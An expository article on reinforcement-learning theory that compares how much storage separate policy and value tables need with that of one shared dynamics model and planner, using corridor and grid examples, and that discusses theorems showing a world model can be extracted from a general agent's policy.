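# How lookup-table storage grows as an agent must succeed across many goals or environments

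## What are the tables and the model that the argument compares?

A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each input with an output, so a program can look up an answer instead of calculating it. An agent (any system that observes a situation and picks a move) can use one if the table holds a good move for every situation it might meet. The usual alternative is a dynamics model, a record of what tends to follow each move in each situation, together with a planner, a fixed program that works out a good move from that record. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from reward, "world model" often means the same thing as "dynamics model". A lookup table and a model with a planner can produce identical behavior, but they differ in how many bits they occupy, and the difference depends on how many tasks the agent has to handle.

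### A corridor with four cells

A small example is a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The cells are the *states*, the situations the environment can be in, so the number of states S is 4. In each state the agent has two *actions*, left (L) and right (R), so the number of actions A is 2. The floor is slippery, so a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Walking into an end wall also leaves it in place. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses a corridor of five states, in which a step outward from either end returns the agent to the middle.

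In the dynamics model of the four-cell corridor, each box gives the possible next cells, with their probabilities in brackets.

| Action | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 | From cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 (1.0) | 1 (0.8), 2 (0.2) | 2 (0.8), 3 (0.2) | 3 (0.8), 4 (0.2) |
| R | 2 (0.8), 1 (0.2) | 3 (0.8), 2 (0.2) | 4 (0.8), 3 (0.2) | 4 (1.0) |

In the standard notation, each entry is P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. There are S × A = 8 combinations of state and action, and each has a probability for each of the four possible next cells, which makes 32 numbers, most of them zero. None of these numbers depends on the agent's goal.

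A *task* is a goal for the agent, such as reaching cell 4 in as few steps as possible. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *policy table* is a policy written as a list of one action per state. The next table shows the policy table for this task, two columns of values, and the policy table for a second task, reaching cell 1.

| State | Policy for cell 4 | Value of L (task: cell 4) | Value of R (task: cell 4) | Policy for cell 1 |
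|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | −4.75 | −3.75 | L (idle) |
| 2 | R | −4.50 | −2.50 | L |
| 3 | R | −3.25 | −1.25 | L |
| 4 | R (idle) | 0 | 0 | L |

The idle entries exist because the list has a row for every state, including those in which the agent is already in its target cell and the task is over.

The storage a policy table needs can be measured in bits. A *bit* is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so k bits can distinguish 2^k possibilities, and recording one choice among A actions takes log2 A bits. With two actions that is one bit per state, so the corridor's policy table takes four bits, enough to single out one of the 16 possible tables. When A is not a power of two, the formula gives a fraction. With five actions it gives about 2.32 bits. A fraction of a bit can't be stored by itself, but three such choices have 125 combinations, which fit in seven bits, or about 2.33 bits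 per choice. Over a long table, the storage wasted by rounding up to whole bits becomes negligible.

A *value table* is a larger record for the same single task. It holds the expected return of each action in each state, where the return is the total reward the agent goes on to collect. Each step here gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches cell 4, so an action's value is minus the expected number of steps remaining. Going right from cell 3 takes one step and fails one time in five, so the expected number of steps x satisfies x = 1 + 0.2x, which gives x = 1.25. Going left from cell 3 takes one step and leaves the agent either in cell 2, which is an expected 2.5 steps from the target, or still in cell 3. The expected number of steps is then 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 3.25. In cell 3, the agent compares the values −1.25 and −3.25 and takes the action with the higher one, which is going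 right. The table holds eight numbers instead of four letters, each stored at a *precision* of b bits. The probabilities in a dynamics model need a precision too.

A planner computes the same values from the dynamics model. One common method starts with a guess of zero for every entry, recalculates each one with the sum just shown, using the latest guesses for the neighbouring cells, and repeats until the values settle. For the second task, the planner runs unchanged with cell 1 as the target. An agent that relies on tables needs a new policy table, and in the corridor every letter in it differs from the old one. If the agent's *task family*, the set of tasks it must handle, contains G tasks, it needs G such tables, while the dynamics model stays the same. If the agent must also succeed under E different sets of dynamics, the storage needed for the model is no longer fixed either.

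### One row per state, or one row per history

A table with one row per state is not enough for some tasks. For example, an agent might start in cell 1 and have to visit cell 4 and then come back. In cell 2 it should go right before the visit and left afterwards, but its table can store only one of these actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study goals of this kind, which are sequences of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. The number of sub-goals is the *goal depth*, n. Because the best action depends on how much of the sequence is already complete, they define an agent as a map from a goal and a whole history (every state and action so far) to the next action. Cifuentes keeps that definition and calls a policy "Markovian" if it depends only on the latest state.

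The state-indexed table for the corridor has four rows however long the agent runs. A history-indexed table needs a row for every sequence of events that could lead up to a decision. Each further step can multiply the number of sequences by as much as S × A, so the table can grow exponentially with time even for a single task. Russell and Norvig's AI textbook puts the table for chess at 10^150 entries, according to a reader's summary in Alex's Notes.

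A smaller table is often enough. For the there-and-back task, the agent needs to remember only whether it has visited cell 4, so the table needs just eight rows, one for each combination of cell and stage. By the same method, a single sequence of n sub-goals needs at most S × n rows. This works because the agent can see which cell it is in and the dynamics depend on nothing else. An agent that has to infer its position, or learn from experience which environment it is in, must remember more of its history. "Policy table" on its own means a table indexed by state.

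### Theorems that say a model is unavoidable

A *necessity theorem* states that any agent that performs well enough over a rich enough family of tasks must carry a model of its environment, whether or not its designer intended it to. These results descend from the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Their regulator responds to a changing system to keep the outcome steady, and it succeeds when the entropy of the outcomes (a measure of their scatter) is as low as possible. They proved that the simplest regulator that achieves this chooses its response as a fixed function of the system's state, and they concluded that making a model is compulsory. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if its regret (its shortfall against the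 best possible policy) stays low under a large set of shifts in the environment. The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues holds the environment fixed and varies the goals, and it recovers approximate transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone. Cifuentes has since extended it to agents that randomise and to environments that the agent can observe only in part.

The meaning of "model" changes over the course of the argument. By Conant and Ashby's 1970 standard, a fixed function from states to responses counts as a model. A policy table is such a function, so the column of four R's above is a model of the corridor, even though it would look the same if the floor were dry. Richens and colleagues object that a policy that takes the same action everywhere would pass this test. Conant and Ashby also allowed that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismissed these as unnecessarily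 complex. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), adds that their proof shows only that a good regulator is *equivalent* to one that first works out the system's state and then acts on it, which leaves open how the regulator works internally.

His repair supposes that the regulator receives information in two rounds. It learns about the system in the first and which of many "games" it has to play in the second. Between rounds it must keep something in memory, with a penalty for using more. If the games are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system call for different play in at least one of them, the smallest memory that still allows optimal play holds exactly the regulator's probabilities for the system's state. So many tasks and a penalty on storage together force the regulator to keep a model, but this model describes the system's current state,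 whereas a dynamics model must predict what will happen next.

A lookup table seems to be the obvious counterexample to this. No row of a policy table records where a move leads. An agent with a correct table for each of G tasks will do as well as any planner, yet it contains nothing that people would ordinarily call a model of the corridor. Artificial life, the field that builds simple lifelike systems, provides less contrived examples. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that many systems in that field do their job apparently without a model, and they rebuild the theorem around how an observer can interpret a successful agent.

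*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that a table can reproduce any finite record of inputs and outputs, so the record alone cannot show what is producing it. The essay proposes looking at size as well. A program that computes a function has a fixed length, whereas a table grows with every input it has to cover, so a box too small to hold the table must contain something else. Size alone does not show what else the box contains, and for a handful of inputs the table may well be shorter than the program. The tables in that essay store inputs as well as outputs. A policy table can store only the actions, arranged in a fixed order of states, which makes it smaller and therefore harder to rule out.

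### Three ways for tables to become too big

The complaint that tables get too big as tasks multiply can mean any of three things, none of which implies another. First, the separate tables together may take more bits than the one shared model. The *crossover size* is the number of tasks at which the two take equal space, and finding it only requires comparing their lengths. Second, the tables may contain enough information for someone who has them, and knows which task each one serves, to calculate the transition probabilities to within some error. Necessity theorems of the 2025 kind concern this reconstruction. Third, the tables may exceed the *storage budget*, the number of bits the agent can hold, in which case an agent made of tables cannot exist on that hardware.

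Tables can be far larger than the model and still be useless for reconstructing it. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that has only next-step goals, of the form "be in one of these states after your next move". Their test environment has 20 states and 5 actions. Any subset of the states can be a goal, so there are 2^20 goals, about a million, and the policy tables for all of them have about 21 million entries in total. The dynamics model has 2,000 probabilities. Yet they prove that optimal choices for every one of these goals put no bound on any single transition probability. This is because if all five actions had the same consequences, every choice would be optimal, so any set of tables is compatible with such an environment, whatever the shared probabilities are.

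An agent's choice of action reveals how two probabilities compare. In Cifuentes's corridor, an agent might have to reach either end and then jump back to the middle on the very next step. It should go left if the jump is more likely to succeed from the left end, and right if it is more likely to succeed from the right end. Its choice reveals which probability is at least as high, but not the size of either.

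A small table can still be enough to recover the model. Suppose someone knows the layout of the four-cell corridor and knows that the floor is equally slippery throughout, but not how slippery. The value table has only eight numbers, compared with the model's 32, but this person needs just one of them. The entry −1.25 means that a successful move takes 1.25 attempts on average, so moves succeed with probability 1/1.25 = 0.8, which determines the whole dynamics model. This works because the person already knew nearly everything about the dynamics. The policy table would not be enough even with that knowledge, because R is the right move towards cell 4 whether steps succeed 80% or 8% of the time.

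The amount of storage the tables need is separate from how informative they are. The 21 million entries for next-step goals take about 49 million bits, or six megabytes, which any phone can hold. With 300 states instead of 20, there would be more than 10^90 next-step goals, and no physical device could hold a table for each, but the tables would be just as uninformative. An agent with three bits of storage cannot hold even one policy table for the four-cell corridor, although that table is much smaller than the corridor's dynamics model.

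## How many bits do separate tables take, and how many does one shared model take?

The bits are easiest to count in a dry version of the four-cell corridor, where every move succeeds. The dynamics model then stores one next cell for each of the eight combinations of cell and action. Specifying one of four cells takes two bits, so the whole model takes 16 bits. A policy table takes four bits, so four tables take as much space as the model. The corridor has only four possible goals, so the tables never take more space than the model. In a larger environment, they usually do so long before every possible goal has a table.

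### What the tables cost

At log2 A bits per state, a policy table takes S·log2 A bits, so separate tables for G tasks take G·S·log2 A bits. In *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) cite Richard Bellman's 1957 result that some policy with one fixed action per state does at least as well, from every state, as any other policy. (A Markov decision problem, such as the corridor, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a cost or reward to optimise.) A table with one action per state therefore loses no performance. They also note that only A^S such policies exist, so giving each its own label takes log2(A^S) = S·log2 A bits.

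Tasks with a deadline need larger tables, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) encodes an ordinary policy as a list with one entry per state, and a time-dependent policy as a table with one entry per state and time step. A task with a 30-step deadline therefore takes as many bits as 30 ordinary tasks.

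A value table has S·A entries of b bits each, so G of them take G·S·A·b bits. With four actions and 16-bit numbers, a value table is 32 times the size of a policy table for the same task. The entries need enough bits to keep the actions in the right order. If moves never fail and the task is to reach a given state in as few steps as possible, each value is a whole number of steps no larger than S, so about log2 S bits per entry are always enough.

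### What the model costs

In a deterministic environment, where each action in each state has one possible result, the model is a list of next states. Each entry is one of S states, so the list takes S·A·log2 S bits.

If an action can lead to any of k states, the model stores k state names and k probabilities for each combination of state and action, which takes S·A·k·(log2 S + b) bits. This slightly overstates the storage needed, since the probabilities add up to 1 and the last one follows from the others.

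When every state can follow every other, the model doesn't need to store state names, because a probability's position in the row shows which state it belongs to. Each row needs S − 1 probabilities, so the model takes S·A·(S − 1)·b bits. Littman and colleagues assume nearly the same layout, but with S entries per row. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* does too, but it allows the number of actions and the number of bits per probability to be as large as the number of states. With n states, the model can then take on the order of n^4 bits, while a policy is still a list of n entries.

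The crossover size is the value of G at which G tables take as many bits as the model. The table below uses the same precision b for values and probabilities.

| Dynamics | Bits for the model | Crossover with policy tables | Crossover with value tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | S·A·log2 S | A·log2 S / log2 A | log2 S / b |
| k possible successors | S·A·k·(log2 S + b) | A·k·(log2 S + b) / log2 A | k·(log2 S + b) / b |
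| Any state can follow | S·A·(S − 1)·b | A·(S − 1)·b / log2 A | S − 1 |

The number of goals at which separate policy tables take as many bits as one shared deterministic model depends only weakly on the number of states. Both a policy table and the model have a fixed number of entries per state, so doubling the number of states doubles the entries in both. The model's entries also grow slowly, because each one names a next state and names must be longer when there are more states to tell apart. With four actions, the crossover is about 27 goals for ten thousand states and about 40 for a million. The number of actions matters more, and with 16 actions and ten thousand states the crossover rises to about 53 goals.

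In the bottom row, by contrast, the model grows with the square of the number of states, S, and the crossover grows in proportion to S.

### A grid of 100 by 100 cells

On a square grid with 10,000 cells and four actions, one for each compass direction, a policy table stores a two-bit action for each cell, so it takes 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. A deterministic model stores the next cell for each of the 40,000 combinations of cell and action. Naming a cell takes log2 10,000, or about 13.29 bits, so the model takes about 531,500 bits, or 66 kilobytes. Twenty-six policy tables take 520,000 bits and 27 take 540,000, so with one table per goal, the tables take more storage than the model starting at the 27th goal.

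If every cell can be a goal, the agent needs 10,000 tables. Together they take 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes, which is still a small file but about 376 times the size of the model.

One or two value tables take more bits than the shared model. A single table with 16-bit entries takes 640,000 bits, which is more than the model. With 14-bit entries, enough for any number of steps up to 10,000, it takes 560,000 bits, which is still more. In a grid without walls, no two cells are more than 198 steps apart, so 8-bit entries are enough, and it takes two tables to exceed the model.

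### One table for every goal

Storing all these values in one table is an old idea. In *Learning to Achieve Goals*, Kaelbling (1993) introduced DG learning, a method for agents whose goal keeps changing. Her companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, describes the table, which has an entry for every state s, action a and goal g. Each entry is the expected number of steps to g if the agent takes a in s and acts optimally from then on. The agent chooses the action with the smallest entry for its current state and goal.

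The table has S²·A entries. In the 100 by 100 grid, that is 400 million entries, or 800 megabytes at 16 bits each. The policy tables take only 25 megabytes because they store just the best action for each pair of state and goal. *Multi-Value-Functions* (Moore, Baird and Kaelbling, 1999) calls this smaller set of tables a multi-policy and shows that preparing for all the goals together can take far less work than preparing for each one separately.

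Part of that saving already appears in how the 1993 method learns. When the agent takes a step, it learns something about where that action leads, which doesn't depend on its goal. Kaelbling therefore has the agent update the entries for every goal after each step, a procedure she calls all-goals updating. She reports that it learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning (the standard way to learn a value table from experience) required. The agent in the grid would use each observed transition for all 10,000 goals and then discard it. The same paper proposes routing the agent through landmarks, which reduces storage from order S²·A to order S^(4/3)·A but makes paths somewhat longer.

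Moves in her test grid had random outcomes. A move north, for example, was equally likely to land the agent in the cell to the north or in any of that cell's four neighbours, so there were five possible next cells. Adding the same randomness to the 100 by 100 grid, with eight bits per probability, increases the model to about 4.26 million bits. The policy tables together then exceed the model in size at the 213th table instead of the 27th, and all 10,000 take 47 times as many bits as the model instead of 376 times.

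### When any cell can follow any other

In the extreme case, a move from any cell can end in any of the 10,000 cells, with probabilities that follow no pattern. At b = 8, the model takes 3.2 billion bits, or 400 megabytes, and the crossover with policy tables is at about 160,000 goals. Policy tables for all 10,000 single-cell goals would take one sixteenth of the space that the model takes. To reach the crossover, the task family would have to include other kinds of goal, such as the roughly 50 million goals of reaching either of two given cells.

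Eight bits is too few to store each of the model's probabilities as a plain fraction. The smallest nonzero fraction would be 1/256, but the average probability is 1/10,000, so most entries would round to zero. An eight-bit code would have to use a logarithmic scale. Using 16 bits doubles both the model's size and the crossover, so the figure of 160,000 is, if anything, too low.

Value tables reach this model's size sooner, at 9,999 goals if both use equal precision. That is one fewer than the number of cells. The two counts are close because the model has a transition probability for each state, action and next state, while Kaelbling's table has an entry for each state, action and goal state. The numbers mean different things, but both lists have about S²·A of them.

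This is a problem for one definition of the difference between the two approaches. Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call a learning algorithm model-free if the space it uses always grows more slowly than S²·A, the space needed to store the environment. They admit this definition is "somewhat unintuitive" but chose it because it is crisp. The definition suits an agent with one task. Their own algorithm keeps a value table and a few counters, on the order of S·A numbers, and they prove it acts near-optimally on all but about S·A steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bounds, for algorithms that build a model, were on the order of S²·A.

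With one task for every state, however, the definition gives odd results. Kaelbling's table contains no transition probabilities but is too large to count as model-free. An algorithm for deterministic environments that stores only a list of next states would count as model-free, because S·A·log2 S grows more slowly than S²·A, even though that list is a complete dynamics model.

### What the planner adds to the bill

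The planner's program can be short. Littman and colleagues write out value iteration, the method used in the corridor, in five steps. If the program takes 1,000 bytes, it adds 8,000 bits to the model's total, and in the deterministic grid the tables still overtake the model at the 27th goal. With a planner ten times as long, they would overtake it at the 31st. An agent with tables also needs a program, but a shorter one, because it only finds an entry. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* says that even with the most efficient encoding, a table grows with its number of entries, so the planner's fixed size eventually stops mattering.

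The planner also needs working memory for the values it calculates. In a grid without walls, these are 10,000 eight-bit numbers, which take 80,000 bits, as much as four policy tables. The planner can reuse this memory for every task. Together, the memory and the 1,000-byte program move the crossover from the 27th goal to the 31st.

The task description, which the crossover formula leaves out, can make a much bigger difference, because a planner has to know what it is planning for. If someone names a goal cell whenever the agent has to act, the planner needs no extra bits, since an agent with tables also has to be told which table to use. Even if the agent stores its own list of goal cells, each one takes only 13.29 bits. But a task could instead assign an arbitrary reward to every cell. At eight bits per cell, describing such a task takes 80,000 bits, four times as many as the policy table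 that solves it. An agent with many such tasks should store the policy tables instead, since they would never take more bits than the model and task list together. The crossover exists only when a task takes fewer bits to describe than its policy table takes to store.

The methods also differ in how long they take to choose an action. At each step, an agent with a policy table looks up one entry, and Kaelbling's agent compares A entries. A planner has to recalculate the values for each new goal. In the deterministic grid, every sweep covers 40,000 entries. If the goal is in a corner, the values can take up to 198 sweeps to settle, so the agent may need about eight million recalculations before it can be sure of its first move.

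With dense dynamics, each sweep takes 10,000 times as much computation, because every entry is now an average over all the cells. Chen and Wang (2017), in *Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems*, prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that finds a reasonably good policy for such a model nine times out of ten needs on the order of S²·A steps, which is 400 million in the grid. In their proof, nearly every action from many of the states leads to a state with no reward, but one action in one state may lead to a permanent reward. The algorithm has to search a large part of the model's array to find out whether that action exists.

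The same paper shows that the layout of the model affects the running time. If each row lists running totals of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves, it has as many entries as before, but the lower bound on running time falls to the order of S·A divided by the error that the user will tolerate. With a tolerance of 0.01, that is about four million in the grid. Both figures are lower bounds and leave out constant factors, so the actual running time may be higher.

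Some programmers choose the larger table for this reason. Path-planning software sometimes uses a path database, which records the best first move from every position to every target. In *Bounded Suboptimal Path Planning with Compressed Path Databases*, Zhao, Chiari and colleagues describe finding a path this way as extremely fast because it needs no search. They list the main drawbacks as the work of building the database and the space it takes up.

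### The answer depends on the description language

The model of the deterministic grid takes 531,500 bits because each entry in the list has room for the name of any cell, as if a move could lead anywhere. Someone who knows that the environment is a grid can put the geometry into the planner and leave most of this information out of the model, which then shrinks in stages.

| What the planner's program already assumes | What the model stores | Bits | Policy tables overtake at |
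|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the layout | A next cell for each cell and action | 531,500 | 27th goal |
| A move ends in one of four neighbouring cells or leaves the agent in place | One of five results for each cell and action | 92,900 | 5th goal |
| A move either goes in the chosen direction or fails | One bit for each cell and action | 40,000 | 3rd goal |
| A move fails only at a wall | One bit for each cell: wall or floor | 10,000 | 1st goal |

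The last row is an ordinary map, which takes half as many bits as even a single policy table with a row for every cell. The first and last rows describe the same environment in different description languages. A description language is the set of conventions that the program uses to turn stored bits into next states.

Moving information into the program makes the program longer, but the rule "go to the neighbouring cell unless it is a wall" takes only a few lines of code. The combined size of the model and the program falls from over half a million bits to perhaps twenty thousand. Changing the language can shorten a description only so far, because a program in one general-purpose language can be run in another by adding an interpreter of fixed length. The shortest descriptions in the two languages therefore differ by at most the length of an interpreter. This difference is small for very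 large environments, but in a comparison between a 10,000-bit map and a 20,000-bit table, the interpreter could easily be longer than either.

A description language that includes geometry can also shorten the tables. In a grid without walls, "move along the row to the goal's column, then along the column to the goal" is an optimal policy for every goal, and it needs neither a table nor a map. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same language for the tables and the shared model.

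In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) compare the sizes of the logic circuits needed to compute an environment's model and its optimal values. These circuits are networks of simple gates that compute an entry on demand instead of storing it. All the circuits have constant depth, meaning that the number of layers of gates does not grow with the problem. The researchers prove that for a broad class of environments, circuits of moderate (polynomial) size can compute the transitions and rewards, while any circuit for the optimal values must be exponentially large. So the model can be far smaller than the values even for a single task, and even when neither is stored as a table. The depth limit matters because it rules out the long calculations a planner uses to get values from a small model.

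They also tested the idea on MuJoCo, a simulator for robot control tasks, and found that approximation errors were consistently lower for the transitions and rewards than for the optimal values. This supports the view that dynamics are often simpler to represent, though approximation error does not measure storage in bits.

The rules for reaching one or two goals can also be much shorter than any accurate model of the environment's dynamics. Suppose each cell of a long corridor has its own degree of slipperiness, with no pattern from one cell to the next. The model then needs a separate probability for each cell, but the policy for reaching the right-hand end is still "always go right".

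In the walled grid, one shared model takes fewer bits than separate tables. The map and a planner that always breaks ties the same way determine all 10,000 policy tables. Since there are 2^10,000 possible maps, there are at most 2^10,000 possible sets of tables. Each set takes up 200 million bits but contains at most 10,000 bits of information about the grid, so the rest of the storage is redundant.

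## Does a table that succeeds at many goals avoid holding a world model?

Whether a table holds a world model depends on which goals it succeeds at. The theorem that Richens and colleagues published in 2025 uses goals that amount to bets on what the environment will do. A table that succeeds at those goals must contain the transition probabilities, in a form that a short program can read. Tables for simpler goals, such as reaching each state in turn, can contain far too little information to reconstruct the model.

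### What the theorem assumes and proves

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can see which state it is in. It is deterministic, so the same goal and history always lead to the same action.

The agent's goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also offer several alternative sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them.

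The *failure rate* δ sets how far the agent may fall short of the best policy. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy achieves a goal 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

From the policy of any such agent, Richens and colleagues calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, and they prove that

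|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When P is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.07 for an optimal agent and goals of depth 101. It rises to 0.22 if the agent has only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but falls to 0.05 if that same agent's goals have depth 2,001. Long goals can therefore make up for poor performance. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than in this formula, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

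### How first moves reveal a probability

The extraction procedure gives the agent a goal that it can meet through either of two incompatible outcomes, and records its first move. In the slippery corridor, suppose someone wants to find the probability that going right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, which is 0.8. The agent starts in cell 1. It can meet the goal by opening with R and then going right from cell 2 five times, with at most k of those moves ending in cell 3, or by opening with L and then doing the same, with more than k of the moves ending in cell 3.

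After the opening move, the agent has no difficult decisions left, because it can always return to cell 2 and the floor determines whether each move right succeeds. The number of successes in five attempts follows a binomial distribution, so with its opening move the agent bets on which side of k that number will fall.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better opening move |
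|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | L |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | L |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.942 | L |
| 3 | 0.263 | 0.737 | L |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.328 | R |

An optimal agent switches from L to R when k reaches the median number of successes. Here that happens at k = 4, which gives an estimate of 4/5, or 0.8. The exact match is partly luck, because any probability between about 0.69 and 0.87 would produce the same five moves. With N visits, the median is within one of N × P, so an optimal agent's switch gives the probability to within 1/N. An agent with a failure rate above zero may take the worse bet when the two chances are close, which can move the switch and add to the error.

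Rare transitions are the hardest to detect. With 50 visits, if a transition has a probability below about 1.4%, the most likely number of successes is zero and "at most k" is always the better choice. The agent then takes the same first action as it would if the transition were impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited goals doesn't have to learn every unlikely transition.

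Each visit adds two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the resulting state. The opening move adds one more, so N visits make a goal of depth 2N + 1. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model. The theorem requires success at every goal up to the given depth, but its proof uses only about N goals for each transition.

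### A table is no exception

The theorem depends only on which action the policy gives for each history and goal, not on how the agent arrives at it. A table that meets the conditions makes the same kind of opening moves as a planner, and the procedure works on it just as well. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error. The table determines such an approximation, so in that sense it holds a world model.

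The decoding procedure raises k in a loop until the opening move changes. This loop is the same for every agent and every environment, so the probabilities have to come from the table. The objection that a clever enough decoder can find a model in anything, by supplying the model itself, therefore has little force here. Richens and colleagues contrast the procedure with training a probe, a small program that predicts features of the world from a neural network's internal activity. With a probe, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe.

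The stronger claim that an agent contains an explicit model and plans with it does not hold for a table, but Richens and colleagues do not make that claim. They write that their theorem proves the policy encodes a world model, and that it does not establish that the agent uses that model in any specific way.

If the corridor floor dries out, someone can correct the probabilities in the dynamics model, and the planner will adjust its moves for every goal. With a table, someone has to find and rewrite every affected row. A table also gives no action for a goal that has no row, even if its other rows contain all the information a planner would need to choose an action.

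A learning method that fills in a table from experience without ever estimating a transition probability is model-free in the usual sense, and the theorem doesn't prevent it from producing a general agent. The theorem only implies that someone could calculate the probabilities from the finished table. Richens and colleagues' discussion heading "No model-free path to general agents" therefore goes too far as a claim about methods, although it follows from the theorem as a claim about the information in the finished agent.

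### The size of a table of bets

Richens and colleagues' test environment has 20 states and 5 actions, so its dynamics model has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 visits, the proof needs the agent's opening move for each transition at every k from 0 to 49. It doesn't need k = 50, because "at most 50 successes out of 50" cannot fail. Only two opening moves can lead to success, so each answer takes one bit, and a table for all 2,000 transitions takes 100,000 bits.

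The agent also has to return to the state in question after each visit. It needs directions to each of the 20 states from every state, which take 20 × 20 × log2 5, or about 930 bits. All the goals can share these directions. The table doesn't need to track the number of successes, because the agent's actions after its opening move don't depend on it.

Most of the 100,000 bits are redundant. For each transition, an optimal agent's 50 answers are a run of "more than k" followed by a run of "at most k", either of which may be empty. The switch can come in only 51 places, so the 50 bits carry at most log2 51, or about 5.67, bits of information. They are a *unary code*, which writes a number as a row of marks, like a tally. Storing only the position of each switch takes about 11,300 bits (2,000 × 5.67) and gives a dynamics model with a precision of about one part in 50.

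The table of bets is therefore about nine times as large as the model it contains. The gap widens as the goals get longer, because the table stores numbers as tallies, which grow in proportion to the number, while the model stores them as ordinary numerals, which grow only with the number's logarithm. At 1,000 visits, the opening moves take two million bits and the model takes about 20,000.

Someone can extract the model by reading only part of the table. Richens and colleagues point out that a binary search, which halves the range of possible switches with every query, is much faster than trying each k in turn. At 50 visits, it needs at most six answers per transition, or 12,000 in total. The agent still needs all 100,000 answers, because it might face any of the goals.

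### What the experiment tested

The proof's goals are awkward to write out in full because each one lists every possible order of successes and failures over the 50 visits, or 2^50 (about 10^15) sequences. In their experiment, Richens and colleagues used a simpler procedure in which each goal has only two sequences.

This version compares unbroken runs. The agent's first choice, between one success and one failure, shows which is more likely. If success is more likely, the agent then chooses between 50 successes in a row and k failures in a row, for increasing k. In the corridor, where success has a probability of 0.8, a run of 50 successes has a probability of about 0.000014. A run of six failures is more likely than this and a run of seven is less likely, so the agent switches to the run of successes at k = 7. Taking the balance point as 6.5 failures and solving P^50 = (1 − P)^6.5 gives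 0.807.

Richens and colleagues say this simpler procedure has weaker error bounds. Cifuentes has since proved that goals with two alternatives are enough to recover the probabilities, with an error on the order of log n/n. The agent can therefore be much less general.

The experiment's environment had randomly generated dynamics, with at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each length. Each agent built a model from its experience and used it to choose its moves. The extraction procedure had access to the moves but not to the model.

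| Steps of exploration | Mean error, goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the agents with more experience. In practice, a low average failure rate seems to be enough for the procedure to work, at least in an environment this small.

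Increasing the goal depth beyond about 50 hardly reduced the error, probably because the remaining error came from the agents' own beliefs. After 10,000 random steps, an agent has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. An estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error that remained.

The agents planned with models, so finding a model in their behavior is expected. The experiment shows that a model can be extracted even when an agent performs badly on some goals. It does not test a table, or any other agent that learned without building a model.

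### How much one ordinary table reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find bets on transition counts unnatural as goals and consider a single ordinary goal instead. In their setting, each state has a reward, and at least two states have different rewards. The agent maximises its total reward over a fixed number of steps, its discounted total (in which later rewards count for less), or its long-run average.

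Harwood and colleagues imagine an observer who starts with a *uniform prior*, treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy table is optimal for the goal. They prove that this gives the observer exactly S·log2 A bits of information about the environment, which is also the number of bits needed to store the table. In the 20-state test environment, that is about 46 bits.

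The proof treats every possible environment as a point in a space and divides that space into regions, one for each policy, containing the environments where that policy is optimal. With A actions and S states, there are A^S policies. The main step is to show that all the regions have the same volume.

Suppose that, in every state where two policies choose different actions, we swap the transition probabilities of those two actions. The second policy now behaves exactly as the first did before, so if the first was optimal in the old environment, the second is optimal in the new one. The swap therefore maps the region of environments where the first policy is optimal onto the region where the second is optimal, and vice versa. Because the swap only rearranges numbers, the two regions have the same volume.

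The regions must also not overlap. For any two policies, the difference in reward is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues construct an environment in which one policy does better than the other, so the difference is not zero everywhere and ties take up no volume. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the environment down to a fraction 1/A^S of the space. Each bit halves the space, so this takes log2(A^S) = S·log2 A bits.

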